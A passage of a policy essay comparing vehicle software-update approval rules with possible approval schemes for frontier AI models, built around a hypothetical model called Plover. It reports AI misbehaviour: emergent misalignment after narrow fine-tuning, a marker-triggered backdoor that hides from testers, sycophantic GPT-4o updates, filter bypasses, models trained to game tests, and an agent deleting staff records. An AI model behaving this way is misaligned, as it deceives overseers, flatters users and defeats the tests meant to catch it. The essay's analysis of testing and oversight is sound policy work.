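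A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait until after this limited release.

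The order gives officials no power to block a release. It also states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but the administration has made clear that it does not intend the framework to become one.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order does not penalise developers who do not take part, but that these developers may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Some critics see the framework as a step towards stricter regulation, while others think a voluntary scheme is too weak for the threat.

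By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

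The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law. The government then released 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit. The public therefore cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether the tests have changed any model's release.

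There are reasons to keep some of this secret, since detailed hacking tests could help attackers and developers could aim just below a published threshold. But secrecy also gives large companies an advantage, a problem that opponents usually associate with mandatory approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out.

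The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would be compatible with a voluntary scheme.

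On 29 September, Trump added a two-page accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
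- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord covers some of the same ground as R155's company certificate, but no authority can refuse or withdraw approval under it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

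The voluntary approach is faster. Officials were receiving models within weeks of the order, whereas a licensing law might take years to pass and put into effect. But the order's testing process covers only cyber capabilities, and a developer that dislikes the results can still release its model, which is the case where mandatory approval would matter most.

### Self-certification as a rival template

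A government could make safety standards binding without approving AI models in advance. The United States regulates cars this way. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety agency NHTSA checks them afterwards. Under a similar system for AI, a developer could declare its model compliant and release it the same day. An authority would then test models on the market and could order the developer to repair or withdraw them. Larkfield could have released its improved spreadsheet model immediately, at its own risk.

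Companies can self-certify only against standards they can check for themselves. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so a company can test a brake or a seat belt and know whether it complies. R155's requirement for "proportionate" mitigations would be much harder to self-certify, because the company would only be declaring that it found its own reasoning acceptable. American carmakers have no federal cybersecurity standard to certify against, only NHTSA's guidelines.

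AI regulators face the same difficulty because nobody has yet written a complete, testable standard for a safe frontier model. The lack of such a standard was also one of the main obstacles to Salvador's certification scheme. Self-certification would remove the wait for approval, but someone would still have to write the standard, which is the hardest part of the work. Where standards are vague, a competent outside assessor can at least challenge a developer's reasoning before release.

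It is hard to tell which system produces safer cars. Around 12 in every 100,000 Americans die on the roads each year, compared with four to five in the EU. But Americans drive more, and their roads, vehicles and driving habits differ, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of type approval. A 2015 study by Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan and colleagues found that cars built to EU standards had a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side collisions than cars built to American standards, but a higher risk in rollovers. These results reflect what the standards required and can't isolate the effect of having an authority approve the design first.

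Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to cheat in laboratory emissions tests, and they passed official checks in both Europe and the United States, where emissions rules, unlike safety rules, require a government certificate before sale. The fraud was discovered after researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. The scandal therefore does not settle whether approval should be mandatory either, and governments need to test products in use whichever system they choose.

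After the Jeep hack of 2015, the maker could recall the cars without any prior approval scheme, but they were already on the road with the flaw, and it was fortunate that the people who demonstrated it were researchers. A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars, so self-certification could work reasonably well for hosted models whose likely failures are limited and reversible. Self-certification would offer little protection if a model had already helped someone make a biological weapon, or if the developer had published the weights.

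## When a changed model would need a new approval

Whether an authority approves a product or its maker certifies it, the judgement applies to one version, and software makers usually change that version soon. Larkfield adjusted Plover's filters almost every day, yet waited three weeks for permission to release its improved spreadsheet work. For cars, R156 handles this problem by letting the carmaker decide first whether an update needs the authority's attention. The authority later checks a sample of those decisions.

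### How R156 sorts updates

Like R155, R156 requires a company certificate before a vehicle type can be approved. The application for this SUMS certificate follows the same steps. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the certificate also lasts for up to three years, but the Dutch approval authority can change or withdraw it early. Under the regulation's original text, available in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, existing vehicle type approvals stay valid when the certificate expires. R155 is stricter because the authority must reconsider existing approvals when a CSMS certificate expires.

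The carmaker must keep a record of every update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it and confirmation that it passed the maker's tests. For approved systems, the maker also stores data for checking that the software is genuine. This is usually a hash, a short string that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

Where a vehicle type uses software identification numbers (RXSWINs), each number covers the approved software relevant to one UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation number, so R79SWIN covers software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering. A register lists every software version the RXSWIN covers, with hashes, before and after each update. The RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, so a steering controller can go through several software versions under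 the same RXSWIN. An inspector can read the RXSWIN, or the software versions it stands for, through the car's standard diagnostic port.

Before releasing an update, the carmaker has to work out:

1. which other systems interact with the one it is updating;
2. whether the update could change a characteristic on which an approval depends;
3. whether it adds, alters, enables or disables any function compared with the approved vehicle;
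4. whether it affects anything else the car needs to run safely.

ICAT, India's vehicle-testing centre, reproduces a UN working group's guidance on these checks in its *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), which covers the Indian equivalent of R156. According to the manual, an update "affects" an approved system if it requires an extension of the approval or a new one. The maker decides this by considering whether the update might change the result of the original approval test under the same conditions.

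If the update does not affect compliance, the maker can release it without contacting the authority. If it does or might, the maker must contact the authority first. As under R155, the authority can let the existing approval stand or ask for a further test report before extending it. The maker needs a new approval if the vehicle no longer belongs to the approved type.

This relies heavily on the carmaker's honesty and competence. The authority periodically audits a sample of the records, so it may learn of a wrong decision only after thousands of cars have installed the update. The reference to test conditions is also narrow, because an update that changed a car's behaviour only on the road, where Volkswagen's diesels failed, would not alter the test result. The third check might still catch such an update if the carmaker answered honestly.

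### A map update and a brake update

Suppose a carmaker updates the road maps in its navigation system four times a year. The maps always use the same data fields and formats, and the navigation system is not type-approved. The carmaker finds that the updates don't affect any approved system, so it sends them without seeking approval. Under the guidance, it can document this class of update once instead of every quarter.

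The answer changes if an approved driver-assistance system takes speed limits from the same map, which the first check should reveal. The maker can then no longer treat every map update as routine. It has to consider whether the new data could change how the system performs in its approval test.

Suppose the carmaker wants to make braking smoother by having the brakes build up pressure more slowly. UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers car brakes, limits the stopping distance in the basic test to 0.1*v* + 0.006*v*² metres from a speed of *v* km/h. At 100 km/h, the limit is 70 metres. The approved car stopped in 62 metres. The new software delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres, so the car now needs 64.8 metres.

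The car still passes, but the result in the approval file is no longer accurate. The maker must contact the authority, which asks for a new test report and extends the approval. The maker assigns a new R13-HSWIN and enters the new software version and its hash in the register. It must also trace the effects on systems that use the brakes, such as stability control and automatic emergency braking, which have their own approvals.

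The maker must then install the update safely. If the installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state, and it needs enough power for both the installation and this recovery. If installing the update while the car is moving could be dangerous, the maker must prevent anyone from driving it during the installation. Any step that requires special skill, such as recalibrating a sensor, has to wait for a qualified person.

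Before installation, users must be able to find out what the update is for, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, they must be able to find out whether it worked. Under the guidance, the duty to inform users does not cover whether they must consent.

In 2018, after *Consumer Reports* measured the Tesla Model 3's stopping distance from 60 mph at 152 feet, Tesla shortened it by about 19 feet with a wireless update. Tesla could do this within days in the United States, where it certifies its own cars. A European driver might reasonably have wanted the improvement just as quickly.

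### What changed in November 2025

In November 2025, WP.29 adopted a "01 series" of amendments to R156 by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). The amendments update the rules on RXSWINs, which originally applied only where a vehicle type used these numbers. Under a reading that the UN working group has since discussed, a maker that updates registered cars must assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses during the update process, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned (GlobalAutoRegs). Company certificates now also name the series of amendments they cover, because a SUMS that met the old rules may have to change to meet the new ones.

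At the same session, WP.29 added an annex to its general resolution on vehicle construction, with wording on software identification for use in individual UN regulations. Under the wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3*, a manufacturer must give the technical service enough information to identify all the hardware and software that influence performance in an approval test. The technical service then records in its report exactly which configuration passed.

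Governments and carmakers still disagree about how to apply all this. Japan raised three points in GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*:

- whether a maker can assign an RXSWIN when it extends an old approval to the 01 series;
- whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the maker's register;
- whether a maker can update approved functions under a regulation that does not yet refer to the new annex.

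The last point matters because many regulations would need to refer to it. A 2026 proposal would amend the regulations on brakes, steering and several driver-assistance systems. In September, the carmakers' association OICA warned that WP.29's request would mean amending more than 100 regulations, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026) reports. OICA had already questioned the value of repeating RXSWIN provisions in each regulation, and feared circular references between the regulations and R156.

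GlobalAutoRegs' 2026 *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* also describes how a maker could get a separate approval for software on cars already registered if the rules or the hardware of new cars have since changed. An AI authority would need a similar procedure for older models still in use. Plover's last two customers kept using it after Larkfield had replaced it, and a filter written for the newer model might not have suited Plover.

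In June 2024, the UN's WP.29 also adopted a document on AI in vehicles. It recommends that software updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless the maker resumes certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*. It also recommends validating AI systems before deployment. The working party first drafted the text as a resolution but renamed it a guidance document because the subject was still immature. Several delegations expected to keep revising it.

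The approval test gives "significantly" a fairly clear meaning for a conventional brake, but the meaning is less clear for software that has learned its behaviour from data. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) calls it an unanswered question whether every major or minor update to automated-driving software needs regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something.

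### Seven ways to change a model

A car's software is divided into named parts, each with an owner, whereas a frontier model is one large network inside several layers of ordinary software. A developer can change the product at any layer.

| Change | What happens | Do the original weights stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | The developer trains a new network | No |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the existing network further | No |
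| System instructions | The developer rewrites the standing text before each conversation | Yes |
| Filters | The developer changes which requests and answers the product blocks | Yes, though a filter that is itself a model may get new weights |
| Tools | Someone connects the model to a browser, a payment system or other software | Yes |
| More computation per answer | The developer lets the model reason for longer or make several attempts | Yes |
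| Customer's fine-tuning | A customer trains a private variant | Yes, but the variant behaves according to new or additional weights |

Changes that leave a model's weights untouched can still matter a great deal, and a regulator who checked only the weights would miss them. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. Its developer, xAI, said the cause was not the underlying model but an update to the software and instructions around it. The update had been live for 16 hours.

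This makes it hard to decide what a model "type" is. R156 defines a vehicle type by the maker's designation and the essential aspects of how the vehicle handles updates. Designation alone would be a poor way to identify an AI model's type, because a developer can replace the weights and keep the name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch.

An authority could treat every set of weights as a separate type and compare hashes to check whether two models were the same. But changing one number in the file changes the hash, so a trivial adjustment would need a new approval just as a complete retraining would. Every customer with a private variant would also need an approval.

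A broader definition would include every model descended from the same pretraining run. That would keep the number of types small, but the original release and a version that someone had trained to assist with fraud would belong to the same type. The authority could instead approve the whole product, including its instructions, filters and tools. This definition best matches what people use, but what is approved would also change most often.

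The RXSWIN partly solves this problem because it separates an exact record of the software from the decision about approval. In a hypothetical AI scheme, the developer would log the hash of the weights and the current instructions, filters and tools after every change. A separate approval number would change only when the authority had to extend the approval. An auditor could then determine which product was running on a given day, but the scheme would still need a rule for when the approval number has to change.

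### Existing tests for a significant change

Legislators and regulators have already written several such rules, mostly for other purposes. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines treat further development by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle.

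Companies can calculate the fraction, but it is designed to determine who has to fulfil the AI Act's duties. It would work badly as a test of whether a model needs new approval, because removing a model's refusals or connecting it to a bank account takes little computation.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to what an approval scheme would need. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reason to think something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools and more computation per answer. The requirement therefore covers changes outside the weights, but it depends on the developer noticing that its earlier reasoning no longer holds.

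SB 53 leaves it to large developers to define, in their own frameworks, when a model counts as a "substantially modified version" that needs a new transparency report. A developer could define the term broadly or so narrowly that few updates would qualify. Under R156, the carmaker also decides first whether an update needs a new approval, but it applies a regulator's definition, and an official later reads a sample of its decisions.

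Aviation researchers have suggested more mechanical triggers. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes recertifying the Air Sight system if its accuracy falls below a set level or its data or architecture changes by more than 30%. New operating conditions and changes to how the system handles uncertainty would also trigger recertification. When the researchers added noise to the test data, the system's predictions drifted by less than 30%, so it would not have needed recertification. A percentage works reasonably well for a system with one narrow task and an agreed measure of success, but nobody has an equivalent measure for everything a frontier model does.

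A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, however, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and their expected benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

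For software that detects bleeding in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided that it still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a separate set of scans and does not raise more false alarms. If a retrained version finds only 93%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. To make the software detect tumours too, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA, because the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

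| Rule | Which changes count | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| R156 | Those that may affect compliance with an approval | Carmaker; the authority audits a sample |
| EU guidelines, for companies modifying another's model | Those using over a third of the original training computation | Modifying company |
| SB 53 | A "substantially modified version" | Developer |
| FDA change plan | Anything outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Manufacturer, within limits that the FDA has approved |

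Of these, the FDA's plan would help Larkfield most. The authority could agree in advance that Larkfield may tighten its filters at any time, as long as the new version passes tests of how well it blocks attacks and how often it wrongly blocks customers. Larkfield could record such changes as a class, like the quarterly maps, and the auditor could inspect a sample. Letting Plover make payments would fall outside the plan.

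The plan would work less well for fine-tuning. A device for brain scans has one intended use, so its maker can list most of the ways retraining might make it worse. People use Plover for spreadsheets, legal questions, programming and emotional support. Fine-tuning it for spreadsheets can also affect the other uses, and a test of spreadsheet skill would not detect those changes.

### Small changes with wide effects

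In February 2025, Betley and colleagues published an experiment showing that the effects of fine-tuning can spread far beyond the subject of the training data. They took models that already behaved well and trained them on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied it with security holes it didn't mention. The examples contained no hostile opinions and no advice about anything except programming.

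The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers they called misaligned, such as dangerous advice or praise for AI enslaving humans, about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

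The effect did not appear in either of two control groups. One was trained on secure code, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. The other was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. An official who reviewed only the code in the training data could not have told this harmless dataset from the harmful one.

The experiment used very little training. If each example contained about 500 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), the dataset came to 3 million tokens, while Alibaba had pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion. Each token takes roughly the same computation in both kinds of training, so the experiment used about one six-millionth of the original computation. The EU's threshold of one third of the original computation is two million times higher.

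Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

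Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. The experiments above used data that was harmful in some way, and a developer improving a spreadsheet function would not deliberately train its model on bad advice. But in 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from about 5% to about 30%. Larkfield would therefore have good reason to recheck Plover's refusals after training it on spreadsheets, even if every example were harmless.

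OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o meant to respond better to users' feedback, use memory better and include more recent data. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system instructions to limit the damage and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

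According to OpenAI, one of the changes was an additional training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The results of the company's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

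None of the rules compared above would clearly have stopped the update. It added no tool and no obvious new function, and a fixed approval test that did not measure flattery would have given the same result as before. Under the EU guidelines, it would have counted as the same model. A developer following SB 53 might or might not have called the change substantial, depending on the developer's own criteria. The strongest warning came from people whose job was to use the model and notice when something seemed wrong.

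### Tracing a change through a network

R156 depends on tracing which parts a change affects. Under the guidance, a carmaker identifies the updated system's interfaces, the systems that communicate with it, and the effects on each. According to the guidance, no process can find every dependency. But engineers have specified the signals that brakes and stability control exchange, so they can list and test those connections. If the radio has no connection to the brakes, they don't need to repeat a braking test after updating the radio.

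A model has no such list for its weights. The same weights help to produce spreadsheet formulas, legal advice and refusals. When a developer fine-tunes them to improve formulas, it has no diagram showing which other behaviours depend on them. This makes the second and third checks in R156 very hard to carry out, because an engineer cannot tell which approved functions the update has not affected.

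*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, gives some direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning also changes how a model processes unrelated prompts. It compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found moderately to highly similar shifts for prompts like the training data and for the unrelated questions that revealed misalignment.

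The same study suggests that tracing could improve. The misalignment affected some questions more than others, and activity inside the models before fine-tuning partly predicted this pattern. A developer might eventually use such measurements to choose which behaviours to recheck. So far they offer some prediction but don't explain how fine-tuning produces the misalignment, and a method that predicts emergent misalignment would not necessarily predict flattery.

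Tracing works better outside the network, where Larkfield can list every tool Plover can use and every filter a request passes through. If Larkfield removes access to payments, it knows that Plover can no longer make payments through that connection. If it adds access, it knows what Plover can now do, but not how Plover will use the access. An authority could therefore borrow R156's method for tools, filters and permissions, and use another method for the weights.

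### Re-running the same tests

The obvious substitute is to retest the whole model after every change to the weights. The developer would run a fixed set of behavioural tests and compare the results with those of the approved version, without having to know how the change worked. The existing approval would cover the new version if the results stayed within agreed limits. Otherwise, the developer would have to repair the model or apply for an extension.

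This would catch some serious failures quickly. A rise in misaligned answers from 0 to 20% or 40% would be unmistakable if the set contained suitable questions. The developer would have to run the complete set even after a change that seemed narrow, because repeating only the coding tests after training on code would miss such a rise. Most of these tests are automatic, so running them all would usually take far less time than Plover's three-week extension.

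Smaller changes are harder to detect, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose Plover fails 4 of its 400 tests before an update and 8 afterwards. The failure rate seems to have doubled, but two runs of an unchanged model that averages 6 failures would differ by 4 or more about three times in ten. With 4,000 tests, a rise from 40 failures to 80 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The limits in an approval therefore have to account for the number of tests, or developers will investigate random variation and overlook real deterioration.

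A fixed set of tests is also better at finding known faults than new ones. OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery, so repeating them more often would not have helped. After such an incident, the authority could add a test, as it added the published attack on Plover's filters to its threat list. But each new test would come after a failure had already reached users, and the developer could compare the results with those of older versions only if it still had those versions and ran the test on them.

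Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An assessor who did not know the marker could have repeated the same questions many times and found almost nothing. Matching test results therefore do not prove that two versions are equivalent, though whether any test before release can find such behaviour is a larger problem.

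Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests, deliberately or not. The authority could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but the results would then be harder to compare over time. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a stable core of questions for comparison, add new ones to look for new problems, and let experienced testers stop an update that seems wrong even if its scores are good. Testers with that power might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but developers could no longer be sure that passing the agreed tests was enough.

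Fine-tuning by customers makes the cost harder to manage. Betley and colleagues altered GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, without access to its weights. If 5,000 customers train private variants of Plover, Larkfield cannot interview each customer, but it could run the automatic tests on every variant before switching it on. If the weights were published, nobody could insist on those tests.

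### Three years and a few months

A car that stays in production for seven years will outlast two of R156's three-year certificates, whereas an AI developer could release many models within one. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, an average gap of 63 days. At that pace, about 17 further releases would fit into three years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 between May and November of the same year, an average gap of 93 days, at which about 12 would fit.

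A company certificate can still work when models change quickly, as long as the company's way of working changes more slowly. Rules about who may approve a release or how long to keep test records could well last three years, but the tests themselves could not. Nor could a procedure that assumes people write and review every change, if AI systems took over much of that work in the meantime. R156 already requires a carmaker to report changes that affect the relevance of its certificate. An AI authority would probably have to treat a major new testing method, or a large increase in automation, as such a change.

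Model approval would be under more time pressure. Plover waited three months for its first approval, about as long as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. If each approval took three months, the authority would have approved GPT-5.1 two months after GPT-5.2 was ready. Developers would either release fewer, larger updates, each harder to assess, or ask the authority to treat most new versions as extensions. In the second case, deciding what counts as the same model would matter more than the original approval.

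## Whether tests before release can predict what a model will do

Repeating old tests after an update is worthwhile only if those tests showed how the approved version would behave in use. This condition is fairly easy to meet under R155, because the regulation deals with attacks on a product whose functions engineers have already specified. The remote-unlock service, for example, is specified to open the doors only for the owner. Any other opening is a failure, and the carmaker's "exhaustive" assessment has to find the ways an attacker could cause one.

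A frontier model has no full specification, so an assessor often can't say what the correct output is. The model's own behaviour is also part of the hazard, as when the payroll agent deleted staff records.

Developers publish documents on how their models should behave. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes OpenAI's, which contains objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours. An assessor can use such a document to criticise an answer, but it doesn't determine the right response to most requests in the way that a lock's specification determines when the door should open.

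Safety engineers have already faced a milder form of this problem. They used to focus on failures, such as a sticking valve, and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. McDermid and colleagues describe how autonomy weakened that assumption. A car's camera and software can both work as designed and still misread a scene the designers never considered, so carmakers now assess the safety of the intended function as well as the risk of failure.

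### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole task of driving. These rules are a closer precedent for AI than R155, because an automated car can cause a crash through its own decision.

The forum voted twice on identical rules, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Members of the 1958 Agreement voted for a UN regulation, with the usual mutual recognition of approvals. The United States, Canada and China, which are outside that treaty, voted for a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global technical regulation takes effect through each country's own rules.

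The UN regulation should enter into force at the end of January 2027, six months after a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, that gives the draft the number 185. Six months is the usual period for objections. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules also expected January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted entry into force in roughly a month. Stopping the regulation would take objections from 13 of the treaty's 62 parties, and those that voted in June were unanimous in favour.

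The maker has four main duties, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and UN News summarise:

- run a safety management system, meaning company-wide safety processes that cover the driving system's whole life and that auditors examine;
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible;
- write a safety case, which argues from this evidence that the system can drive safely;
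- monitor and report on performance after sale, with equipment in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data.

The safety management system resembles R155's CSMS. The rest of the list differs greatly from a brake test with a fixed stopping distance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The maker must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and no instrument measures either of these.

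A fixed test course would poorly predict how a car handles varied traffic, and a maker could tune its software to the course, as Volkswagen tuned its diesels to pass laboratory emissions tests. The looser approach leaves more to the assessor's judgment. In March, officials were still working on guidance for interpreting the rules. In May, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the question.

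FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as final proof of the technology. That seems right, because Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. It shows what kind of evidence regulators will accept, but not yet how well that evidence predicts crashes.

### How an operating domain limits what a maker has to prove

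The safety case for an automated car only has to cover the conditions in which the system may drive, such as particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. The maker states these conditions, called the operational design domain.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on 12 kilometres of city streets at up to 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow. The company can survey every junction on the route and ignore motorways and mountain passes, because the shuttle will never drive on them. It can also use the speed limit to calculate the distance at which the shuttle's sensors must reliably detect a pedestrian. If the shuttle reacts in half a second and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h. From 100 km/h it would need about 91 metres, and sensors that were adequate for the city might not detect a pedestrian reliably at that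 distance.

The shuttle must also recognise when it is about to leave its domain. It can measure its speed and position precisely, detect snow fairly well, and stop somewhere safe when it nears a limit.

A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary, so Larkfield can't survey everything customers do with Plover the way the shuttle company surveys its route. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people, so the designers limit the force it can use. In a factory the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to disable it before they start work. An assessor who knew only the robot's design could not tell which safeguard mattered more. One of the three researchers had advised on an electric car and found that even a motor is hard to assess out of context, because a carmaker might fit one per axle or one per wheel.

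An authority could try to create a domain for Plover by approving it for only some uses. The shuttle can use its speedometer to check whether it is within its domain, but Plover has little besides the text of a request to indicate whether a use is approved. A request to find weaknesses in a payment system might come from the system's owner or from a thief. Filters that try to tell them apart can fail, as Larkfield's did in Finnish.

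Limits on tools are more dependable. If a payroll product has a tool for reading staff records but none for deleting them or paying anyone, it cannot do either, whatever a user writes. An authority could therefore assess a narrow product built on Plover much as it would assess the shuttle. But the authority would still have no bounded safety case for Plover itself, which is what Larkfield sells.

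### What thousands of clean tests can prove

Suppose Larkfield runs 30,000 tests and Plover passes them all. Assume that the tests are independent and have the same mix of requests as real use. If Plover's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0001. The authority can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 10,000 failures daily.

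The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show it. Larkfield would need about 300 million tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that Plover fails no more than once a day on average. It might manage that many short, computer-marked questions, but hardly that many ten-hour agent tasks.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want authorities to set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to before anyone does such a calculation. They take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Proving that by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers also rely on the design, tracing each requirement through the software and adding backups for critical parts, but a model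 developer can't trace a requirement through billions of weights.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical method for estimating how often small random changes to an input make a network go wrong. On networks of 300 neurons, small enough to calculate the true probabilities exactly, its estimates were within 1% of them. Their case study is an automatic braking system, which has a narrow task and a clear definition of failure. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, and they say its statistical assumption may not hold in some cases, such as language models. It is therefore better suited to a car component than to Plover.

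Even 1 in 10,000 is too optimistic a limit for real use, because the assumptions behind it rarely hold. Suppose only 30 of the 30,000 tests were in Finnish. Passing all 30 rules out only failure rates above about 9.5% for Finnish requests. If 1% of real requests, or a million a day, are in Finnish, the model could pass every test and still fail about 95,000 Finnish requests a day.

Users also look for failures on purpose. Once someone had published a way past Plover's filters, others could copy it thousands of times, and a failure rate measured before then no longer predicted much. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading language models switch between refusing and fulfilling harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Short test questions also can't reproduce the conditions of a long task, where an agent may be acting on its own earlier mistakes by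 its thousandth step.

Adding a second safeguard helps less if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the first. If two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But if both learned mainly from English text, a harmful request in Finnish may get past both. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest that the engineers' methods for analysing such failures could help to judge the strength of AI guardrails.

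### Abilities that testers discover late

Developers sometimes find that a larger model can do something its smaller predecessors could not. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the metrics researchers chose.

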